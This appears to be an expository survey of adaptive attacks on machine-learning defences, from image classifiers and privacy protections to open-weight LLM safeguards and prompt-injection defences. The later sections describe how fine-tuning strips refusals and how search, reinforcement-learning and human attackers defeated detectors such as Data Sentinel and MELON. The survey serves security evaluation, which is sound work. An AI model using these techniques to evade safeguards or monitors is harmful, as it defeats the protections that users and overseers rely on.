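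The point at which the attacker averages also matters. The original evaluation of Mixup Inference, which blends each picture with randomly chosen others, ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting alterations. Tramèr and colleagues recommend averaging the gradient at every step instead, because averaging the results of several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. By computing the gradient through the whole blending procedure, they cut accuracy from roughly 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

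Attacks on some defences have to handle both randomness and a missing gradient. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture with a procedure that has no usable gradient. Against one version on CIFAR-10, BPDA, which approximates the missing gradient, left 35% accuracy on its own and 15% when combined with 40 random draws per step. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the underlying classifier without the deletion and reconstruction, and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. They concluded that training on damaged pictures had made the classifier slightly robust.

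### Choosing what to maximise

Fixing the gradient doesn't help if the attack optimises the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If an attack could still fail after reaching the highest possible loss, the loss is inconsistent.

Attackers usually start with the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the right label. Suppose a classifier has ten labels. On one altered picture it gives the right label 40% and each of the others about 6.7%. On another it gives the right label 45%, one wrong label 50% and the rest 5% between them. The first picture has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but the classifier only mislabels the second. By this strict test, then, even the usual loss is inconsistent. The *margin loss* avoids the problem by comparing scores directly:

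$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the *logit* for label *i*, the raw score the network computes before converting scores to probabilities. The margin loss is positive exactly when a wrong label has the highest score.

The cross-entropy and margin losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. However, as Croce and Hein explain in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more certain, until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying every logit by a large constant causes this without changing any predicted labels. On one published CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry in the gradient was zero until they divided the logits by a constant. The margin loss keeps its gradient in this case, but the size of that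 gradient still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which cancels the scale.

Inconsistent losses cause more trouble with defences that can reject a picture as well as label it. One defence uses a separate detector for each label, picks the label whose detector scores highest, and rejects the picture if that score is low. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers seemed to have done everything right and initially expected it to survive. But the designers tested it with an attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong labels. If the right label scores 4 and the best wrong label scores 3, raising both by 2 increases this loss from 3 to 5, but the classifier still gives the right label.

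Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong label at a time. They raised its score relative to all the others until it led by a small margin, then raised it further so that the defence wouldn't reject the picture. They repeated this for all nine wrong labels and kept the best result. With the threshold set so that the defence rejected 5% of ordinary pictures, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. A consistent loss is often easier to write for a targeted attack, because the attacker knows which score must be highest.

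A second detector rejects pictures whose logits change too much under random noise. It can detect standard PGD, which makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong label. It can also detect attacks that look for the smallest successful change, because they end so close to the boundary between two labels that noise often restores the original label. The designers had combined PGD with EOT, which helped with the noise but did not fix the excessive confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead used a loss that makes the altered picture's logits match those of an ordinary picture from another class. The defence then caught 17% or 10% of the altered pictures, depending on the version, and none when they combined this loss with EOT.

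An attack can succeed with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR is a defence in which three networks vote on the label. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because two matching votes decide the label whatever the third network predicts. They planned to write a better loss if this one failed, but the attack cut accuracy to 1.5%.

### Choosing how to search, and which parts to attack

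The choice of search method can matter as much as the loss. Another defence trains a group of networks to disagree with each other about the wrong labels. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.01. They ran PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% without changing the loss. Tripling the step size gave 26%, running 50 steps gave 20%, 250 steps gave 10%, and three attempts per picture gave 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture the model already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. This gave 5%, and repeating it gave 0%.

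Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence if it has usable gradients. One team had tested its defence, which compresses pictures before classifying them, with adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression when computing the gradient, their attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels in a handwritten digit, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

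Tramèr and colleagues also recommend looking for the few parts of a complicated defence that matter, and sometimes leaving the others out of the attack. One classifier combined four terms into each label's score, and its designers' attacks on the full score did poorly. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term varied much between labels, and attacking that term alone cut the classifier's accuracy to below 5%. An attack like this still succeeds only if the resulting picture fools the full defence.

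### Running the attack and revising it

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, give a recent example of the whole loop of adapting an attack. The defence feeds the classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and takes predictions from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax rescales these predictions and then takes the third-highest score for each label.

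Zhang and colleagues first plotted the loss around a picture and found it full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, so randomness had caused some of the spikes. They also suspected CrossMax, so they replaced it with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples. The resulting examples also worked on the original defence, which showed that CrossMax had been masking the gradient. Each row of the table adds a change to the PGD attack, and all the figures are for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

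| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Search on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Average over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% |
| More steps and draws, margin loss | 11.3% |

Simply running PGD for longer beat AutoAttack, probably because many steps also average out some of the randomness.

Attack code can contain errors too. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues measured the limit on changes to a picture separately at each stage of a multi-stage attack, which allowed changes up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished pictures to disk and test them on the original defence with a separate program.

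### k-Winners-Take-All, from claim to break

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) masked gradients on purpose in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. Most image classifiers use ReLU, an operation that sets negative values to zero and passes on the rest. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with one that keeps the *k* largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. In the version with the strongest results, *k* was a tenth of the layer's size.

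Suppose a layer produces the values 5, 4.01 and 4.00, and *k* is 2. The layer passes on 5 and 4.01. A tiny change to the picture could lift the third value above the second, and the next layer would then receive different inputs and might give a very different result. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide layer, even small changes to the picture will very probably alter which values the layer passes on. They argued that the network's output therefore jumps so often that gradients are almost useless to an attacker. They also argued that training still works because jumps are rare when the weights change instead of the picture.

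The defence's designers knew about BPDA but thought their defence would resist it, because they knew of no smooth function that could replace the new operation. They also thought that even if one existed, an attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would build up.

They tested networks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031 and reported the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks. With ordinary training, a ReLU network scored 0.0% and a k-Winners-Take-All network 13.1%. With *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training, the two networks scored 43.6% and 50.7%. They also tried adversarial examples made on a different network, which did less damage than the gradient attacks. They took this as a sign that the defence lacked the weakness Athalye and colleagues had found in others, where attacks without gradients did better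 than attacks with them. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later comparison of defences, points out that if this were true, k-Winners-Take-All would be the first defence in which gradient masking stopped both kinds of attack.

Tramèr and colleagues doubted the test because examples carried over from another network rarely succeed more than half of the time, so they can't disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%. Xiao and colleagues had not tried attacks that query the defended network and use its scores or labels, and they had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, with no repeats.

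Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down without improving reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss along a line away from an ordinary picture. It was roughly level, jumped, and levelled off again, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient described only the level stretch where it was measured, so it missed the jumps that mattered to the attack.

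This is the staircase from the rounding example, and there is a way to climb it without finding a smooth substitute. The attacker can compare the loss at two points on either side of the input. At 0.36 the rounded value is 0.4 and at 0.56 it is 0.6, a rise of 0.2 over a distance of 0.2, which gives a slope of 1. For a picture, the attacker draws random changes δ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and combines many such comparisons. With *M* points in mirror-image pairs, the usual estimate is

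$$g(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big]$$

Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random points for each estimate, with σ equal to the perturbation limit. They propose an attack based on differences of this kind, but their printed formula averages gradients at the random points, which is not equivalent. In the rounding example, averaging gradients would still give zero, because the slope is zero on every stair. A k-Winners-Take-All network isn't completely flat between jumps, so averaging its gradients might give some information, but only differences in the loss capture the jumps.

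After 100 steps with this estimate, accuracy fell to 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training, compared with claimed accuracies of about 13% and 50%. Xiao and colleagues may well have been right that no smooth substitute exists, but the attack didn't need one.

The second result is worse than it looks, because a similar network reaches more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone. Adversarial training can only teach a network to resist the examples that its attack finds, and against this defence, the attack used in training found few. Tramèr and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem in ME-Net. Its accuracy with adversarial training was 32% once they averaged over its randomness, which is also lower than adversarial training achieves alone. They advise anyone who combines a defence with adversarial training to use a strong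 adaptive attack during training as well as in the final test.

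## How far did published claims fall under stronger attacks?

Between 2017 and 2020, three research teams re-tested 32 published defences against adversarial examples, and only two proved as robust as their designers had claimed. Nicholas Carlini belonged to all three teams. In later re-tests, privacy protections and the safeguards built into downloadable language models have mostly also proved weaker than claimed.

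### Ten detectors, 2017

The earliest of the three re-tests dealt with *detectors*, which try to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. Several teams had turned to detection because attempts to make networks label such pictures correctly had mostly failed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined the ten methods in the first seven papers that proposed detectors. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but has to train a copy on other data.

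Six of the ten did much worse than reported even against the attacker who knew nothing, because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. One detector, which uses the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of the adversarial examples made by two simple methods, including the single-step attack used on the panda. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack, still not aimed at the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the new examples and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

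Carlini and Wagner measured how much an attacker who knows the detector had to change a picture, in ℓ2 distance and with no upper limit, to fool both the classifier and the detector. One method adds an eleventh label, "adversarial", to the ten labels for handwritten digits and trains the network to use it. It caught 98.5% of the examples made without taking the detector into account. When the attacker treated the eleventh label as one more answer to avoid, the attack succeeded every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Of the ten methods tested, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

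Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. One used principal component analysis, which describes pictures by the directions in which they vary most. Its designers had found that adversarial digits put unusual weight on directions in which ordinary digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border around each MNIST digit. Its pixels are almost always exactly zero in ordinary digits, and the attacks had changed them slightly. An attacker can avoid this unusual weight by restricting which directions the attack changes, and on CIFAR-10 the difference didn't exist.

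The hardest of the ten detectors to beat switches off random parts of the network, classifies the picture many times, and rejects it if the answers vary too much. It caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. Their loss varied too widely in size for the search to work, so they replaced it with one averaged over several fixed random draws. The new attack beat the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than those needed to fool an undefended network, though they were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they hadn't completely broken, and they called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

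### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

Randomised defences did no better than the others the following year. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and were accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. Seven masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Two of the seven relied mainly on randomness, and the attacks reduced both to 0% accuracy. One was the random resizing defence described earlier. The other drops random units inside the network, and its designers had tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step.

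PixelDefend uses a model of ordinary pictures to replace each input with a similar but more typical picture, then classifies the replacement. Its designers thought that nobody could attack the whole system, because the gradient vanishes passing back through the replacement step and the attack would take a lot of computation. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced that step with the identity function on the backward pass, as in the rounding example, and accuracy fell to 9%.

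Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers wrote a special attack for the encoded pictures and used it for both adversarial training and testing. They reported 80% accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues reproduced with the same attack. Athalye and colleagues' own attack cut accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. In the original results, adversarial examples carried over from another network had already cut accuracy to 67%, even though the white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attack should do at least as well as transferred examples, so this one must have been too weak.

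The attacks only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest one that a trained generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator could itself produce, so a perfect version of the defence would pass them on unchanged. The real version searches for the closest digit imperfectly, which seems to have protected it. Their best attack on the real version succeeded 45% of the time.

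### Thirteen defences, most already tested adaptively, 2020

These results changed how researchers tested their defences. Earlier designers had often shown only that existing attacks failed. In the blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) counts only three of the thirteen papers in the 2020 re-test as lacking an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues still weakened all thirteen defences using techniques that were already well known.

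The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for defences from the 2018 and 2020 re-tests. The claimed figure comes from the designers' own tests, and the re-tested figure is the lowest accuracy the critics reached within the same ℓ∞ limit.

| Defence | Re-test | Limit | Claimed | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
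| Adversarial training | 2018 | 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 2018 | 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 0.031 | about 50% | 0.16% |
| Networks that each predict a digit of a code | 2020 | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Networks trained to disagree | 2020 | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2020 | 0.031 | about 50% | 32% |
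| Mixup Inference | 2020 | 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| A separate detector for each label | 2020 | 0.031 | 55% | 37% |

Accuracy under attack fell by very different amounts. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they tested, but one fell from a claimed 57% to under 5% and another from 57% to 43.9%. They say they aimed to show that the original tests had been too weak, not to reduce accuracy to 0%.

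Carlini was concerned that the defences failed in the same way as before. It worried him most that the designers knew about gradient masking and argued at length that their defences didn't rely on it. He writes that in all these cases the defences did rely on it. That seems slightly too strong for the whole set, since Tramèr and colleagues saw no sign of masking in the defence with a separate detector for each label. Its designers had made a different mistake, the inconsistent loss described earlier.

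Some defences' original results should have made their designers suspicious. One defence compresses handwritten digits before classifying them, and its designers claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker may change 55 pixels, even though earlier work had shown that changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. Another defence, which combines several networks and a lot of randomness, mislabelled the same unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could beat it by submitting the original picture until it made a mistake.

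The only defence in the set that didn't concern images was a detector for speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks, one of them similar to the attack that later worked. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake because the designers' attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on how much they could change the recording. Such an attack should always succeed, if only by drowning out the speech. Their own version succeeded on every recording, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system without the detector.

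### Why an old adaptive attack fails on a new defence

An attack that beat an earlier defence gets around whatever made that defence hard to attack, but a new defence may be hard to attack for a different reason. Its designers have often read about the old attack and added a component that stops it.

Two detectors show how this happens. The earlier one relied on the idea that a classifier's answer for an adversarial example tends to change under random noise. Attackers beat it with examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence, since a little noise doesn't change those answers. The later detector, described earlier, runs PGD on each picture. It keeps the noise test and also rejects pictures whose label takes too many steps to change. High-confidence examples take many steps, so the old attack fails, and an attacker who ran only that attack would conclude that the detector works.

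Copying only part of an old attack causes a similar problem. Earlier defences that deleted or scrambled pixels at random had fallen to attacks that both approximated the missing gradient and averaged over the randomness. ME-Net's designers used the approximation, but instead of averaging over the randomness they restarted the attack several times, and each restart still followed gradients from single random draws.

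### What survived

The 2018 re-test is informative because the same people, using the same tools, reduced several defences to 0% accuracy but couldn't disprove the claims for two others, both forms of adversarial training. If they had broken every defence they tried, we could learn little from any one break, because the task might be impossible. Plain adversarial training, as proposed by Mądry and colleagues, scored 47%, a point above the original claim, probably because of small differences in measurement.

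The other survivor, cascade adversarial training, also learns from examples made on a previously trained network. Its designers had claimed only 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, where plain adversarial training achieves over 70%. Athalye and colleagues credit them with testing it against a strong attack. So a weak defence can survive a re-test because its designers measured it honestly.

The 2020 results also support adversarial training. The three defences in the table that kept the most accuracy in that year's re-test all included it. Adding Mixup Inference to an adversarially trained network made little difference to its accuracy under attack, and the other two defences kept less accuracy than adversarial training does alone. But k-Winners-Take-All also used adversarial training and ended with near-zero accuracy, because the attack used in training was too weak.

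The evidence in favour of adversarial training is thinner than the evidence against the other defences. In a few sentences, Athalye and colleagues report that their attacks succeeded on some pictures but did not contradict the published claim, and that its designers had already run the standard checks for gradient masking. They add that adversarial training is difficult to apply to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and that training on ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of change. Even within its own threat model, it fails on more than half of the pictures in CIFAR-10.

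The pattern has continued for image classifiers, even though designers are better informed. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, which Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2024, still masked gradients six years after Athalye and colleagues showed how common the problem was.

### Privacy defences, where averages hid the worst cases

Privacy researchers have found similar overstatements. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and a *membership inference* attack tries to work out whether a particular record was in that data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a certain disease, for example, the attack could reveal that someone has it. The best-known protection is *differentially private* training, which limits how much any single record can influence each update of the model and adds random noise. It provably limits how well these attacks can work, but strong versions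 make the model less accurate. Many researchers have therefore proposed defences without proofs, which they hope will stop realistic attacks with less loss of accuracy.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five of these. They found that earlier tests had underestimated the defences' leakage by about a factor of ten, and that the ranking of the five changed completely. They blame the earlier results on weak attacks, averaging over records, and unfair comparisons.

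Aerni and colleagues based their attacks on the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many models, some with a given record and some without it, then checks which group the target model more closely resembles in how well it does on that record. Comparing models on each record separately helps because some records are much harder to learn than others, so a single cut-off would misjudge many of them. Aerni and colleagues adapted LiRA to each defence, since some designers had used older attacks or hadn't adjusted their attacks to unusual parts of their defences. Earlier researchers had shown that some privacy defences alter the model's loss in a way that defeats standard attacks but not others, much as gradient masking does for images.

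Averaging results over a whole data set was a separate problem. Researchers usually report the *true positive rate*, the share of training records that the attack correctly identifies, at a low *false positive rate*, the share of other records that it wrongly identifies as training records. The false positive rate is commonly set at one in a thousand. The resulting average measures what fraction of people are exposed, but not how badly any one of them is.

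Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It publishes whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anybody else. If *D* is the set of all records tested, members and non-members together, then any attack satisfies

$$\mathrm{TPR}\;\le\;\mathrm{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}$$

On a dataset of 50,000 records, the attack's true positive rate is at most 0.102% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while random guessing would get 0.1%. The defence therefore looks almost perfect, and adding more people whose data it protects makes it look better still, even though the person it names has no privacy in any of these tests.

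Differential privacy avoids the problem because its guarantee applies to each record separately. In its simplest form, it says that for any record and any attack

$$\mathrm{TPR}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$$

These rates are now probabilities over the randomness of training, for one fixed record. The privacy parameter ε is unrelated to the perturbation limit. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can have more than about a 0.27% chance of identifying a member. With ε = 8 and the same false positive rate, the bound is about 300%, so the guarantee gives no useful limit.

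Aerni and colleagues measure the worst case without a proof by adding *canaries* to the training data, which are artificial records made to resemble the most exposed real ones. They measure the attack's success on these records alone. The result overstates the risk to a typical person, but a privacy defence most needs to protect the people most at risk.

The unfair comparisons were with differentially private training. Designers had claimed that their defences gave better accuracy at a reasonable level of privacy, but none of the five papers compared its defence with a differentially private model more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues built one that, like the defences they were testing, reached at least 88%. They did this by using newer techniques and adding so little noise that the privacy proof became meaningless. This model leaked less than all five defences under the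 same attacks. It is therefore the best of the group on current evidence, but like the others it has no useful proof, so a stronger attack might show that it leaks more.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Developers of *open-weight* language models publish the weights for anyone to download. They usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads it can train it further, which is called *fine-tuning*. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that a few steps of fine-tuning, each a single update of the weights, are enough to remove ordinary safeguards. The paper proposes a method called TAR and claims that attackers can't remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of steps.

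Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined claims of durability in several case studies and warned against relying too heavily on current methods. They recommend that designers limit their claims to narrower threat models that they have clearly defined and thoroughly tested, though they don't argue that durable safeguards are a hopeless goal.

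Developers can narrow a claim of tamper resistance by stating how many fine-tuning steps the safeguard withstands. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computation, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Fine-tuning a large model costs real money, so a limit on steps could be meaningful, but only if the steps are expensive enough to deter some attackers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data that had been filtered to remove dangerous knowledge. It reports that the models appear to resist more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried, but cautions that comparisons are rough because the studies differ in models, data and settings. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the test at 10,000 steps and estimates its cost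 at about $200. At that rate, a few hundred steps would cost less than $20. The models were fairly small, and the post's author knows of no rigorous study of how the cost of removing safeguards grows with model size.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) concludes that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that even simple attacks work against them. The evidence that filtering the training data works better comes from the people who proposed that method.

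Studies of these safeguards still use different attacks, threat models and measures of success, which *TamperBench* (2026) describes as a crisis in the field. It offers a shared set of tests and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of attack. It argues that the problem is becoming urgent because the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

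### How critics choose their targets

Critics choose which defences to re-test, so adding up these results can't show that nearly all defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences of 2020 by hand. Each had been accepted at one of three leading conferences, and each had to illustrate a different idea. If the thirteen had instead been a random sample from a large pool, breaking all of them would have shown with 95% confidence that at least 79% of the pool could be broken.

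*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* didn't select only easy targets. Its authors included a new training loss because it strengthened an earlier defence and they expected it to be a strong candidate. They chose k-Winners-Take-All because it masked gradients on purpose, and its success would have contradicted what most experts believed. They also report every defence they initially selected, so they didn't drop the ones that held up. One of the four authors, Aleksander Mądry, helped to develop adversarial training, the main rival to many of the defences, but this doesn't affect whether a given adversarial example works.

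The re-tests of 2017 and 2018 gave researchers less freedom to choose which defences to test. Carlini and Wagner tested methods from the first papers on detection, which avoids selective choice but probably tests a new idea at its weakest. Athalye and colleagues tested every defence at one conference that met their conditions, so seven broken out of nine is a real failure rate, though only for that group. The group excludes two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. It also includes a detection method that, according to Athalye and colleagues, its designers never intended as a defence.

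Even a complete count of published defences would be weak evidence about unpublished ones. Carlini reports that researchers submitted between fifty and a hundred defences to each of the three conferences in the most recent round. He thinks reviewers favour papers that claim high accuracy under every threat model and reject sound papers that claim less. If he is right, exaggerated claims are more common in accepted papers than in researchers' work as a whole. But he also says that many defences with obvious flaws never get accepted, which would make the accepted ones better than average.

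Publication may also distort the record of attacks. Carlini notes that designers who break their own defence usually have nothing to publish, so we rarely hear about defences that failed early. Critics who fail to break someone else's defence have a similar problem, so a defence that resisted several unpublished attacks may look the same in the literature as one that nobody tried to break.

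## Do defences of language models hold up under adaptive attack?

Most published defences of language models have failed once researchers attacked them adaptively. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve and got past most of them on more than 90% of target tasks, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks on language models are less dependable than attacks on image classifiers, so a low attack success rate is weaker evidence that a language model defence works.

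### Why text is harder to attack than pictures

Projected gradient descent works on a picture because each pixel value can change slightly in the direction the gradient gives. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and an attacker can replace one token with another but can't change a token slightly. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, so a gradient exists, but it only describes tiny changes to those numbers, and no real token corresponds to a tiny change.

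Finding an attack string is hard mainly because tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't follow a gradient in small steps. The number of possible strings matters less, at least when they are short. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, far fewer than the 10^3780 allowed versions of a CIFAR-10 picture. The best-known workaround for discrete tokens, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to swap, then tries the swaps on the model and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens.

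The attacker also needs a measurable objective. Since "harmful" has no formal definition, attackers trying to get past jailbreak safeguards often maximise the probability that the answer opens with a phrase of agreement. But a model can agree and then write nothing useful, and the judge model may still count the attack as a success.

Success is easier to check with prompt injection, but a yes-or-no result doesn't tell the attacker whether a failed attempt came close. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind tried to fill this gap while testing its Gemini models. One of their attacks maximises

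$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_i\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log q_j$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th token of the command the attacker wants, and *q*ⱼ is the probability of the *j*-th token of a refusal. Suppose the command has 20 tokens, and the model gives the first a 1 in 10,000 chance and each of the others 99%. The geometric mean is about 62% per token. That looks promising, but the model would issue the command less than once in 10,000 tries. The score also rises when the refusal becomes less likely, even if the command doesn't become more likely. This loss is inconsistent by the standard Tramèr and colleagues set for image attacks. Shi and colleagues tried several variations, and none worked much better.

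Companies also update the models behind their public services without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out. A researcher who repeats an attack a few months later may be attacking a different model.

### Old lists and small budgets

Faced with these difficulties, many designers of defences skip adaptive attacks and instead run a fixed list of old jailbreaks or injections, or a general-purpose optimiser such as GCG with little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade ago.

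Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested it only with old injections. They trained the model on injections that had worked against Gemini 2.0, then tried 1,799 prompts containing such injections on both models. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then built new injections against Gemini 2.5 using an attack called TAP, in which one model writes many variations of an injection and keeps developing the most promising. TAP's best injection worked on 94.6% of test conversations when the assistant was reading a calendar and 53.6% when it was reading email. The old injections covered different tools, so the 18% isn't strictly comparable with these figures.

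The training reduced the attacks' average success rate by about 47% across three attacks and the two settings. On the calendar task, the success rate of an attack that appends random-looking tokens fell from 98.6% to zero.

### Four attackers, twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. Each one repeatedly proposes some text, checks how well it worked, and keeps and revises the most promising attempts.

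- The gradient attacker was GCG, which needs full access to the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and used this one on a single defence.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that wrote a candidate, saw the response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. It had 32 such sessions per target, and training then adjusted its weights towards whatever had scored well. It also received the section of each defence's paper that explains the method. Its score included how probable the target model found the wanted output, so it needed more than the model's text.
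- The search attacker kept a pool of candidates and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the best of them, while another model graded each one from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 queries per scenario and mostly saw only outputs, though against some detectors it also saw their confidence.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and its commands.

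Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computation that would take. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

Three of the defences add text to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO adds a passage automatically optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Attacks using reinforcement learning defeated RPO on 98% of harmful requests, and attacks using GCG defeated it on 96%.

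Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ, which targets prompt injection, failed in every case. Attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an assistant handles tasks such as email and scheduling while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. The search attack raised this to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to early adversarial training for images, which taught networks to resist a fixed set of weak examples and failed against stronger ones.

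Four defences put a separate detector in front of the assistant. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on known attacks, and Model Armor is a Google product. The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to do so. Its paper reported almost no missed attacks, including attacks by GCG. Attacks found by reinforcement learning got past it every time by redefining the task so that the model did what the attacker wanted and still repeated the key.

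MELON runs the assistant twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise whatever the assistant has read. If the assistant issues the same command both times, the command probably came from the text, not the user. With Llama-3.3 70B as the assistant, the search attack beat MELON on 76% of tasks without any information about how MELON worked. Once the attacker had the paper and the code, it wrote instructions that applied only while the assistant was doing the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

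The table gives attack success rates on 80 AgentDojo tasks for two assistants. The "fixed" columns use the injection template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
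| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

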